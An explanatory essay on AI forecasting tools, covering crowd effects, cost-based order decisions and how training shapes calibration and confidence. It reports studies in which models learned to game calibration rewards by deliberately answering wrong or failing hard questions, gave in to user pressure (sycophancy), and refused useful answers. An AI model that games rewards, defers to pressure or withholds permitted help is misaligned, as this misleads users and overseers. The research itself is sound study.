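A crowd's average forecast is often better than most of its members' because their errors partly cancel. Shared advice can reduce this benefit even while it makes individual forecasts more accurate on average. Suppose five shopkeepers guess sales of 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160 coats, and 100 sell. Their average error is 36, but their median guess is right. If all five see an AI forecast of 120 and move halfway towards it, their guesses become 80, 95, 110, 125 and 140. Their average error falls to 20, but the median is now off by 10.

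Schoenegger and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether chatbot assistants make a crowd's forecasts worse. In their planned analysis, neither assistant made the crowd's median forecasts worse. When they left out a confusing bitcoin question, the median forecast's error score was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 for people with the careful assistant and 0.28 for people with the overconfident one. So the overconfident assistant hurt the crowd on questions where it had helped individuals. Because the two analyses disagree, the researchers remain largely undecided about the effect on crowds. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites another study in which AI advice made individuals more accurate and the crowd less so.

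Consulting different models would help if their errors were independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had already resolved. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If k equally good forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average is worth

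k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Three models at 0.77 are worth about 1.2, and three people at 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

This correlation overstates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would miss every outcome by the same amount. Part of the 0.77 therefore comes from events that were hard to predict. All three models also put the chance of "yes" too high, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is stronger evidence of similarity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by using multiple-choice questions and counting how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. It found substantial agreement, and more of it among more accurate models.

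On 113 Metaculus questions, Aitchison and colleagues found that three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, still gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4's differed more. Grok 4 ranked only third by itself, yet removing it from the best combination of five forecasts lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1.

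### Whether the models' errors have reached human crowds

Spiro also looked for the models' influence in Metaculus's community forecasts, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but the movement was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.36) after Spiro allowed for the fact that people and models both move towards the truth as evidence arrives. The spread of the community forecasts across questions didn't shrink either.

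Spiro gives several reasons to treat this null result with caution. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting it, and a reliable test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, with a community Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Finally, the community forecast is a median, so it might not shift if a minority copied a chatbot.

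The timing is a further weakness. Spiro compared the "after" forecasts, made from February 2023 onwards when few people had used a chatbot for long, with forecasts from later models that nobody could have consulted then. AI systems now forecast about as well as Metaculus's professionals, which makes deferring to them more tempting, so the result is weak evidence about crowds in 2026.

Influence may also be hard to detect because the models learned from human writing. Before ChatGPT's release, the community's errors across five topics resembled the models' errors (a correlation of 0.87). Both overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by about 25 points. The resemblance disappeared afterwards, but with only five topics, that change could easily be chance. If the models did inherit people's biases, a forecaster who consults one may mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.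 A group can protect itself by collecting and keeping everyone's estimates before anyone sees the AI's forecast, so that it can compare that forecast with estimates the AI hasn't influenced.

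## Answering a user who wants one number

A shop owner who has seen the forecast for winter coats may still say, "Just give me one number." The request is reasonable, because the supplier needs to know how many coats to send. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, argues that the request confuses the forecast with the decision about how many coats to order, which depends on costs that the forecast doesn't include.

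### The best order depends on the costs

Suppose customers are equally likely to want 60, 80, 100, 140 or 220 coats. Each missed sale costs the shop 3 dollars in lost profit, and each unsold coat costs 1 dollar in storage. If the shop orders 100 and customers want 60, the 40 leftover coats cost 40 dollars. If customers want 220, the 120 missed sales cost 360 dollars. The table gives the average loss over the five outcomes for this shop and for two others with different costs.

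| Coats ordered | Missed sale 3, unsold coat 1 | Both cost 1 | Missed sale 1, unsold coat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 136 | 48 | **56** |
| 100 | 108 | **44** | 68 |
| 120 | 96 | 48 | 96 |
| 140 | **84** | 52 | 124 |
| 220 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

The three shops have the same forecast, but their best orders are 140, 100 and 80. Compared with ordering 140, the first shop would lose 24 dollars more by ordering the median of 100 and 12 dollars more by ordering the mean of 120.

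The rule behind these answers comes from asking whether one more coat is worth ordering. Let u be the cost of a missed sale, o the cost of an unsold coat and F the chance that customers want no more coats than the shop has already ordered. The extra coat stays unsold with probability F, which costs o. Otherwise it prevents a missed sale, which saves u. It is worth ordering as long as

u(1 − F) > oF, which means F < u / (u + o).

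So the shop should keep adding coats until the chance of having enough reaches u / (u + o). Statisticians call this order the u / (u + o) *quantile* of the distribution. With u = 3 and o = 1, the target is 75%. An order of 100 is enough 60% of the time and an order of 140 is enough 80% of the time, so the shop should order 140. With the costs reversed, the target is 25%, and 80 is the smallest order that reaches it.

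The textbook chapter applies the rule to a baker who expects to sell 500 bagels a day, with a standard deviation of 80. A bagel costs 10 cents to make and sells for 1.50 dollars, so a missed sale costs 1.40 dollars and an unsold bagel costs 0.10. The baker should therefore aim to meet all demand on about 93% of days (1.40 / 1.50), which means making about 618 bagels. Missed sales and unsold bagels would cost an average of about 16 dollars a day if the baker made 618, compared with about 48 if the baker made 500.

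Users often don't know their costs exactly. The cost of an unsold coat is fairly easy to work out, but the cost of running out is harder to estimate because a disappointed customer may buy something else, come back later or never return. The chapter cites research on a mail-order business in which the indirect costs of running out were almost twice the lost revenue. Some managers respond by demanding a 99.99% chance of never running out, which leaves them with too much stock.

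A rough idea of the costs is often enough. In the coat example, 140 is the best order whenever a missed sale costs between 1.5 and 4 times as much as an unsold coat, so an owner can choose 140 knowing only that running out is "two or three times worse" than having coats left over.

### Which number suits which penalty

A user who isn't ordering anything and wants the "best" forecast still has to name a penalty for errors. Gneiting lists the number to report under each common penalty. The table applies some of those results, along with the quantile rule, to the coat forecast.

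| Penalty for an error | Best single number | For the coats |
|---|---|---|
| The squared gap between forecast and outcome | The mean | 120 |
| The plain gap | The median | 100 |
| The gap as a percentage of the outcome | A median that gives small outcomes more weight | 80 |
| None within 20 coats, and a fixed penalty beyond that | The middle of the 40-coat range most likely to hold the outcome | 80 |
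| 3 for each coat too few, 1 for each coat too many | The 75% quantile | 140 |

The mean and the median agree when the distribution is symmetric, as *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* points out, but demand is often lopsided.

Businesses often use the percentage penalty. In three surveys that Gneiting summarizes, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents judged forecasts by their percentage error. This penalty favors low forecasts, because a 40-coat miss is a larger percentage error when 60 sell than when 220 sell. A forecaster whose bonus depends on it therefore does best by reporting 80. If an owner with costs of 3 and 1 then orders 80 coats, the average loss is 136 dollars instead of 84.

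A user who asks for "one number" may also want a target rather than a forecast or an order quantity. In an example from the textbook chapter, a firm forecasts sales of 100,000 units, sets its sales staff a target of 110,000 to motivate them, and orders 120,000 in case demand is high. All three numbers are reasonable, but a user who asks for one and receives another will be misled.

### When the question is yes or no

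Gneiting notes that an event probability is a mean. If "it happened" counts as 1 and "it didn't" as 0, a 60% chance has a mean of 0.6. A user who finds 60% too vague and wants a plain "yes" is asking the tool to round it, and rounding at 50% is right only for someone whose best threshold for acting is 50%.

Suppose the forecast gives a 60% chance of selling at least 100 coats, and a second delivery would save a shop 100 dollars if that happens. One shop can book the delivery for 20 dollars, so its cost-loss threshold is 20%. Another pays 80 dollars, so its threshold is 80%. If both are told "yes" and book, the first gains 40 dollars on average and the second loses 20.

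The first shop got a good result by luck. If the chance falls to 40%, the rounded answer becomes "no", and the shop passes up an average gain of 20 dollars. If they had been given the probability, both shops could have chosen correctly each time. A tool that knows the user's costs can reasonably reply "Yes, book it", because this reply is advice about a decision rather than a forecast of the event.

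### Five possible replies

A tool can answer the coat shop's owner in at least five ways. The table assumes costs of 3 and 1 and shows how much more the owner would lose, on average, by following each reply than by placing the best order, 140. These losses are calculated from the example, not measured in an experiment.

| Reply | Sample answer | Time for the user | Average decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
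| Refuse | "Sales are too uncertain for me to give one number." | Little at first, then the work of making a guess | 126 dollars if the owner orders 50 |
| Number alone | "100 coats." | Almost none | 24 dollars |
| Number with its range | "100 coats, with a 60% chance of between 80 and 140." | A few seconds | 0 to 24 dollars if the owner orders between 100 and 140 |
| Ask, then answer | "Which is worse for you, running out or having coats left over, and by how much?" Then: "Order 140." | One more exchange | 0 |
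| Number first, more on request | "100 coats, if running out and leftovers cost you the same. I can also give you the range, or an order that fits your costs." | Almost none, or one more exchange | 24 dollars, or 0 if the owner follows up |

Refusing does the most damage here, even though it looks cautious, because the owner still has to order something and doesn't get a forecast that would have helped. Refusing makes more sense when the tool has no useful information, though even then it could give a very wide range.

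A single number is fine when little depends on it. It is least useful when the distribution is lopsided and an error in one direction does more harm than an error in the other, and a user who sees only "100" can't tell whether either is true.

The range takes a few seconds to read and, in most experiments, doesn't make people follow the forecast less. It helps only if the owner can use it to decide how much to order, so one who reads "80 to 140" and still orders 100 gains nothing from it. In a study by Goodwin and colleagues, production planners didn't make better decisions when they had ranges.

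### When a question is worth asking

The answer to a question is useful only if it could change the advice. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect without it. Suppose the tool thinks the owner's costs are equally likely to be 3 and 1 or 1 and 3. Without asking, its best suggestion is 100 coats, which loses 88 dollars on average. If it asks, it can suggest 140 coats in the first case and 80 in the second, with average losses of 84 and 56 dollars, or 70 overall. The question is worth 18 dollars, so the tool should ask if answering is less trouble to the owner than that. For an order a hundred times smaller, the question is worth only 18 cents, so the tool should answer without asking.

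Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested this kind of weighing in tasks such as medical diagnosis and flight booking. Weighing matched or beat the best rules that had the model ask whenever its confidence fell below a hand-picked level. M R and colleagues trained a model to ask more useful questions and had 76 people use it to recreate reference images. People matched the images better with the trained model than with the untrained one, with fewer questions and in less total time. These tasks aren't forecasts, but the results suggest that one well-chosen question needn't burden the user.

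Asking a clarifying question before answering is less useful when the user can easily correct the answer. In simulated conversations in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the assistant asked fewer questions once users could respond to a wrong answer, and it needed less clarification overall. This supports giving the number first.

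However, the simulated users knew what they wanted and could see when an answer missed it. An owner who reads "100 coats" can't tell that the number is based on equal costs. The owner can correct that assumption only if the reply states it and the owner reads it before placing the order.

Asking questions first can also make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation, and they may not notice. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people considered an assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Those people felt better understood and rated the effort of answering as low, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 76% of the correct recommendations unchanged, compared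 with 61% for the others, but they also accepted unchanged 52% of the recommendations that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39%.

They were especially likely to accept an error on a topic the assistant had asked about. The recommendations also depended on their answers, so the study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a better-fitting recommendation. The coat shop owner might likewise answer a question about costs and then not check the order. A reply such as "Order 140, because you said running out is three times as costly" at least shows the owner which assumption to check.

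### Whether the tool gets the order right

Asking about costs helps only if the tool then uses them correctly. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave three older models repeated ordering problems of this kind. Like people, the models tended to order too little when missed sales were costly and too much when leftover stock was costly, even when given the correct formula. GPT-4's errors were up to 70% larger than people's in earlier experiments, while GPT-4o's orders were close to the best ones.

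Newer models do better with help from a fixed rule. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash and a standard ordering rule, which works from past demand and the two costs, on 1,320 simulated inventory problems. On a scale based on profit, the rule alone scored 0.445 and the model alone 0.494. The score was 0.501 when the model forecast demand and the rule turned the forecast into an order, and 0.538 when the rule proposed an order that the model could change. The model was better than the rule at detecting shifts in demand and using facts such as the season, but by itself it matched its orders less closely to the costs.

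People improved the orders further. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, those who saw the combined system's order and reasoning before making the final decision scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the system alone on the same problems. So a tool that gives one number would do well to present it as a recommended order, with reasons, that the owner can change.

### Three meanings of "resisting"

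People can mean three different things when they say a forecasting tool should resist a demand for one number, and each has a different drawback for the user.

*Withholding a number* is the refusal in the table. It leaves the user to guess, and in the coat example it costs the most.

A range the user didn't ask for takes a few seconds to read and may annoy them, but they still get the number and can ignore the rest.

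A tool that refuses to shrink the range or move the forecast under pressure can still give a very short answer. It can reply "100 coats" at once, with no range, and still resist in this sense by staying at 100 when the owner insists that it must be 200.

An assistant that holds firm should still change its forecast if the owner reports that the only other coat shop in town has closed, because that is evidence, but not if the owner just repeats the request more forcefully. Raising the recommended order from 100 to 140 after learning the costs is not giving in, because the forecast stays the same.

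The tool can also offer a narrower range if it lowers the stated probability to match. If an owner finds "80 to 140" too wide, the tool can offer "80 to 100" and state a 40% chance instead of 60%. Keeping the 60% label would make the forecast overconfident.

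## How training pushes a model towards or away from confident numbers

What developers reward in training partly determines whether a forecasting tool keeps its 60% estimate when a user asks for certainty. Most chatbots are trained with rewards for answers people like, and people often like confident ones. Developers can also reward probabilities that match how often events happen, but that training usually scores a single answer, not how the model responds when a user argues.

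### From people's choices to a model's habits

Training on human preferences has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Suppose one answer is "You will sell 100 coats", the other is "Probably about 100, though 80 to 140 is quite possible", and 70% of people choose the first.
2. Developers train a *reward model* to give each answer a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. The usual formula puts the chance that people choose answer A over answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A 70% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.85.
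3. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The third step can exaggerate people's preference. Developers usually add a penalty, with a weight β, for moving away from the original model. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of the confident answer by e^(0.85/β). If the model began with even odds and β is 1, it ends up giving the confident answer 70% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds become about 4,800 to 1. Real training stops short of this ideal, but it can still turn a moderate preference into an answer the model gives almost every time.

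Training is especially likely to reward forecasts for how they sound, because people compare the answers before the outcome is known and can't yet judge whether they are right.

### What a hedge costs

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this bias in five public reward models. They used questions with known answers, including school mathematics and general knowledge, and checked how often the correct answer scored higher than a wrong one. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of the correct answer and left the wrong one unchanged, the share of questions where the correct answer scored higher fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 to 30.6 points across the models.

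Hedging didn't raise the scores of wrong answers either. A good reward model should score a hedged mistake above a confident one, but on the mathematics questions, the reward model at the top of a standard ranking did so 0.7% of the time.

To correct the bias, the researchers compared the reward model's internal activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers. They used the average difference as a direction that represents hedging, and removed that direction from the activations before the model calculated its score. Afterwards, a hedge changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +3.6 points, depending on the model. Average accuracy on a broad benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

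On questions that the reward models got right, the correction made the four newer ones less likely to score the plain correct answer above the hedged one. The rate fell from at least 85% to between 56% and 77%, so training on these scores would push a language model less strongly towards direct answers when it is right. In another test, answers were labelled "confidence: low", "medium" or "high". Removing the confidence directions in full doubled one model's ability to match the label to the correct answer, but cut another's by more than half. A half-strength correction worked better for that model.

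Fein and colleagues didn't train any language models with the corrected scores, so the effect on finished chatbots is unknown. They also tested hedges like "I'm not sure", which people penalize in human advisers too, and a plain "60%" might be penalized less. Sadi and colleagues found that models hedged only 11.1% of their correct answers and a larger share of their wrong ones. This fits the bias, although other parts of training could also explain why hedges are rare.

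### Training a model to agree

Reward models also give higher scores to answers that agree with the user (*sycophancy*). When Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model had answered correctly, the models scored the user's wrong answer highest 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction didn't fix this, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

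*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether training a model to agree also worsens its calibration, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The prompts contained wrong answers, and the model earned +1 for agreeing with them, −1 for contradicting them and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for using words that express certainty. Sahoo then measured *calibration error*, here the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

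| Model | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.097 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 0.103 | 54.9% |

The rise of 0.006 is small and could easily be chance (p = 0.38), despite the paper's title. A standard recalibration afterwards cut the agreeable model's error from 0.107 to 0.042 on a subset of the questions. Sahoo thinks longer training might do more damage, since the original model already tended to correct the planted answers.

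The test may also have missed overconfidence in what the model writes to users. Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the four options on ordinary questions. A model could keep those probabilities well calibrated and still write "Yes, definitely" to a user who wants to hear it.

### What happens when the user pushes

The closest evidence on forecasts comes from Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*. They asked models for probabilities in three tasks, including forecasting how a conversation, such as a negotiation, would end. They then added a sentence in which the user predicted an outcome, and measured how far the model's log odds moved towards it. The last column shows where each average shift would move a 50% forecast.

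| Model | Shift in log odds | A 50% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.398 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | 76% |

Some of this movement may be reasonable, because a user's opinion can be evidence. To test this, Atwell and colleagues also attributed the same belief to a named stranger. GPT-4o mini moved 0.323 towards the stranger's belief, so attributing it to the user added little. The smallest Llama model didn't move towards the stranger's belief at all, so nearly all of its shift was deference to the user.

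*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separated pressure from evidence more strictly, using 36 scenarios in which somebody such as a manager or customer pushed for a conclusion without adding any facts. Qwen3-8B's stated probabilities moved 0.6 points towards the demand on average, which could be chance, but its recommendations for action did shift that way. Similarly, a tool with an insistent owner could keep its forecast at "60%" but change its advice to "Order 220." Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities moved 8.6 points away from the demand, which is also an error because the facts hadn't changed. Telling a third model, Gemma 3 12B, to ignore pressure made it follow demands less, but its forecasts moved more in total because some now moved the opposite way.

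Tests on newer models mostly count changed answers instead of measuring shifts in probability. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted a user's answer in 15.0% of cases when the user simply repeated it. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked slightly less often. Across all the tactics, 84% of adoptions came at the first push. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) also found that models were most likely to concede at the first challenge, and two GPT-6 models conceded less often to stronger appeals. A tool that resists a user's first "just tell me yes or no" will therefore probably resist the third as well.

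*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when the user made false claims.

It is hard to tell from counts of changed answers how much a model's forecasts moved. According to *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a mild opposing opinion flips answers about 40 percentage points more often when the model is close to undecided than when it is certain. A move from 51% to 49% counts as a flip even though the forecast has barely changed, and a move from 70% to 95% is a serious error that the count misses. The counts also depend on how the pressure is worded. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), replacing a single pressure script with twelve others lowered the measured rate of giving in by 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.

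Asking a model to rate its confidence doesn't reliably make it stick to its answers either. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, models were easier to talk out of their answers when they also had to rate their confidence. None of these experiments had a user reject a range or probability and demand certainty, so how much that would change a model's answer is still unknown.

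### Rewarding the right probability

Developers can train against overconfidence by scoring the stated probability with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which rewards honesty. The best-known method is *Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards* (RLCR), from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Ordinary training for reasoning gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound answer. In RLCR, the model also states its confidence q, and the reward is

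c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model should also give its best answer. The table shows the expected rewards when the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

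| What the model does | Ordinary reward | RLCR reward | Brier term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer and states 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| Gives its best answer and states 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Gives a worse answer and states its true 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Ordinary training produced 63.0% correct answers with a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR produced 62.1% with an error of 0.03. On mathematics, the error was 0.26 with ordinary training and 0.10 with RLCR, and accuracy was almost the same.

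Calibration was worse on unfamiliar subjects. On six other sets of questions, the model trained on paragraphs had a calibration error of 0.40 before either kind of training, 0.21 after RLCR and 0.46 after ordinary training. Even after RLCR, its confidence was off by 21 points on average. A tool trained on economics questions might not be calibrated when it forecasts coat sales.

The improvement came mainly from the reward. When the researchers prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without that analysis still reached an error of 0.09.

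### Rewards that models can game

The last column of the table above shows why the Brier term needs the reward for correctness. With the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models learn to exploit this. A small Qwen model trained on the Brier term alone got almost every question wrong. Models trained on rewards with this flaw sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

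Weighting the Brier term twice as heavily as correctness also lets a model score higher by deliberately failing hard questions. If it tries to answer correctly and honestly reports its chance p of being right, it earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. On the hardest questions with missing paragraphs, a model trained this way was 9.6% accurate, compared with 21.0% under ordinary training. On the easiest, the figures were 53.0% and 62.7%.

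Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that can't be gamed this way but differ in how they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. RLCR penalizes overstating and understating confidence by ten points equally. One of the new rewards gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. For an answer that is right 80% of the time, stating 90% lowers the expected reward about twice as much as stating 70%. All these rewards favor the true probability in theory, but training is imperfect, and a model may end up erring in the direction with the smaller penalty.

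Models mostly behaved as predicted. Ordinary training produced the most overconfidence, rewards that penalized overstatement more heavily produced less of it, and RLCR was well calibrated on one of the mathematics sets. The reward harshest on overconfidence also reduced accuracy on the easiest questions in a harder set from 53% to 33%. A developer who wants a cautious forecaster should therefore check that caution hasn't reduced its accuracy.

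### Training on events that have resolved

When the developer chooses the event to forecast, a model can't improve its score by answering wrongly on purpose, because it only states a probability and can't change whether the event happens. Developers can therefore use a scoring rule by itself.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, this way on 7,076 questions built from news events. For each question, the model read only articles published before a cutoff date and produced eight forecasts. Training then made the forecasts that scored better than the group's average more likely. If four forecasts were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and the event didn't happen, their rewards would be −0.04, −0.16, −0.36 and −0.64. The average would be −0.30, so training would encourage the first two and discourage the others.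 A single question can push the model the wrong way, but training on thousands of questions should favor sound probabilities.

A common version of this method also divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group. Turtel and colleagues left that step out because it changes the scale of the rewards from question to question and so distorts the incentive to be honest.

One study compared five scoring rules for training a model to forecast, using 965 new questions. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186, and always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.204. Training on the Brier score reduced the model's score to 0.165 and its calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057. Training on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome produced almost the same Brier score and a lower calibration error, 0.043. The weakest rule, which mostly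 penalizes errors around 50%, left the calibration error at 0.095. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences between the best rules may be due to chance.

Too much training on outcomes can undo the improvement it brings to a model's forecasts. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this training improves the Brier score by 5% to 10%, but warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after many passes through the questions. A likely reason is that each question has only one outcome, so a model that memorizes the outcomes scores best by forecasting 0% or 100%. Developers can limit this by stopping training early.

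### Rewarding the whole conversation

All of these methods score a single probability, which a program reads from the end of the model's answer. In a conversation, a user can reply, "I don't want 60%, I want to know." These methods don't score how the model replies to that, so it may do what preference training taught it to.

Liu and colleagues call a model *factually* calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and *faithfully* calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches its internal confidence, which they estimate from how consistently it answers the same question. A forecaster can be factually calibrated on a benchmark but not faithfully calibrated in a chat. One safeguard is a written record. The instructions for the forecasting agent in *AlphaBet* (2026) require a notebook of evidence with a probability, and the final forecast must match that probability exactly.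 A developer could check replies to an insistent user against the notebook.

Training could also reward the reply itself. Suppose that a simulated user pushes back on a forecast and the model answers again. The reward could be

−(p − y)² − w(l − y)² + u.

Here p is the probability in the model's last reply, and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. A second model reads the whole reply and estimates l, the probability an ordinary reader would take from it. The second term uses this estimate because a reply can state "60%" and then add "so you can count on it", which suggests a higher probability. The weight w sets how much this estimate matters. The bonus u rewards giving the user a usable answer, such as a number in the first line.

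If the model's estimate is 60%, reporting certainty raises its average penalty by 0.16 in the first term and, with w set to 1, by 0.32 in total. If its estimate is 90%, the total increase is only 0.02. If sounding certain also raised the bonus by 0.05, the model would score best by reporting 60% estimates unchanged but every 90% estimate as a certainty. The bonus therefore shouldn't come from a preference-trained reward model that favors confident answers. The logarithmic score would also help, because it penalizes near-certain mistakes more heavily.

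The obvious way to exploit a reward for resisting pressure is to hedge every forecast. The formula discourages extreme hedging, since a model that always gives 50% when its own estimate is 90% loses 0.16 in each of the first two terms. But giving 80% instead of 90% loses only 0.01 in each, so even a small extra bonus for cautious language would produce vague forecasts. Sahoo's experiment gave a bonus of 0.2 for a hedge, which would be more than enough. For ranges, the interval score can replace the Brier terms.

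A model could also refuse to give a number. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes two penalties for a missing forecast, −1 and −0.25. An honest forecast never has an expected reward below −0.25, so either penalty removes any gain from refusing, though with the −0.25 penalty a model whose honest forecast is 50% gains nothing by answering. The developer also has to fix the question in advance, because a model that can choose the event can get a high reward from an easy forecast, such as a 99% chance that the shop will sell at least one coat.

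The simulated users need to be designed as carefully as the formula. If they always push towards the wrong outcome, the model will learn to move the other way, as Llama did in Guo and Cui's test. The direction of each push should be random, so that it carries no information about the outcome. Some users should also bring real evidence, or the model will learn never to change its forecast.

Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model to give probabilities that followed from its own earlier estimates. When they took one sample per question, one training method reduced the model's shift towards the user's belief from 1.161 to 0.696, and another reduced it to 0.776. When they averaged five samples per question, the second method increased the shift from 0.505 to 0.774, so the benefit is uncertain.

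Models may also learn to resist only the kind of pressure they met in training. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) therefore includes 200 test prompts that imply the pressure within the question, such as by mentioning a professor's opinion or three years spent defending a view. A coat shop owner might similarly pressure a model without demanding anything, by writing, "I've already told my supplier we'll sell 200."

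## Whether forecasting tools should be trained to resist such demands

Training can make a model keep its forecast when a user insists on certainty, but the developer has to decide how the model should resist. The model could withhold the number, add a range the user didn't ask for, or refuse to overstate its confidence. These responses burden the user to very different degrees, so an argument that justifies one may not justify another.

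### Withholding the number

The main argument for withholding a number is that people use whatever number they get. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical essay, describes a chatbot that tells a customer to expect a package in three to five business days, although it has no access to shipping records. DeVilling blames preference training, in which raters mark down answers that admit ignorance. Students in Jones and colleagues' study often followed an assistant that was always wrong, which gives the worry some support, but the researchers had told that assistant to argue for wrong answers.

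DeVilling's example also shows why refusing is usually a mistake. "Three to five business days" is a fair forecast if most packages take that long, but the customer doesn't know that it comes from typical deliveries instead of tracking data. Adding a clause that says so would fix this and still give the customer an estimate to plan around.

Many users also need a single figure for reasons unrelated to overconfidence, such as filling in a form with one box for expected sales. In a budget covering several shops, one number per shop is the right format if that number is the mean, because the means add up to the mean of the total. Ten coat shops that each have a mean forecast of 120 coats and a median of 100 should budget for 1,200 coats, while the medians add up to only 1,000. Ranges don't add up this way, because good seasons in some shops partly offset bad seasons in others.

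Withholding the number is also paternalistic, because it assumes the user can't be trusted with an estimate. *Our approach to the Model Spec* raises a related concern, that if OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A shop owner who wants a sales figure isn't asking for anything harmful, and if one chatbot refuses, another may supply a number with no warning.

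The evidence on accuracy also counts against refusing. In Schoenegger and colleagues' 2023 experiment, people made smaller errors even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. Newer models forecast better, so withholding their numbers would reduce users' accuracy more.

### Adding a range the user didn't ask for

A single number doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. A forecast of "100 coats" looks the same whether the forecaster expects 95 to 105 or 60 to 220. DeVilling illustrates this with a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence in each answer and gets 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it writes every answer as "The answer is X", users can't tell that three in ten are wrong. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) argues that developers owe people information about a model's uncertainty as well as explanations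 of its decisions.

Leaving out ranges is more serious for a chatbot than for a consultant, because the consultant misleads a few dozen clients while the chatbot's default reply reaches everyone who uses it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, mentions "hundreds of millions of users". Alexander points out that forecasts of this quality used to take a team of superforecasters weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Those clients could ask the team how sure it was, but a shopkeeper using a chatbot may not think to ask.

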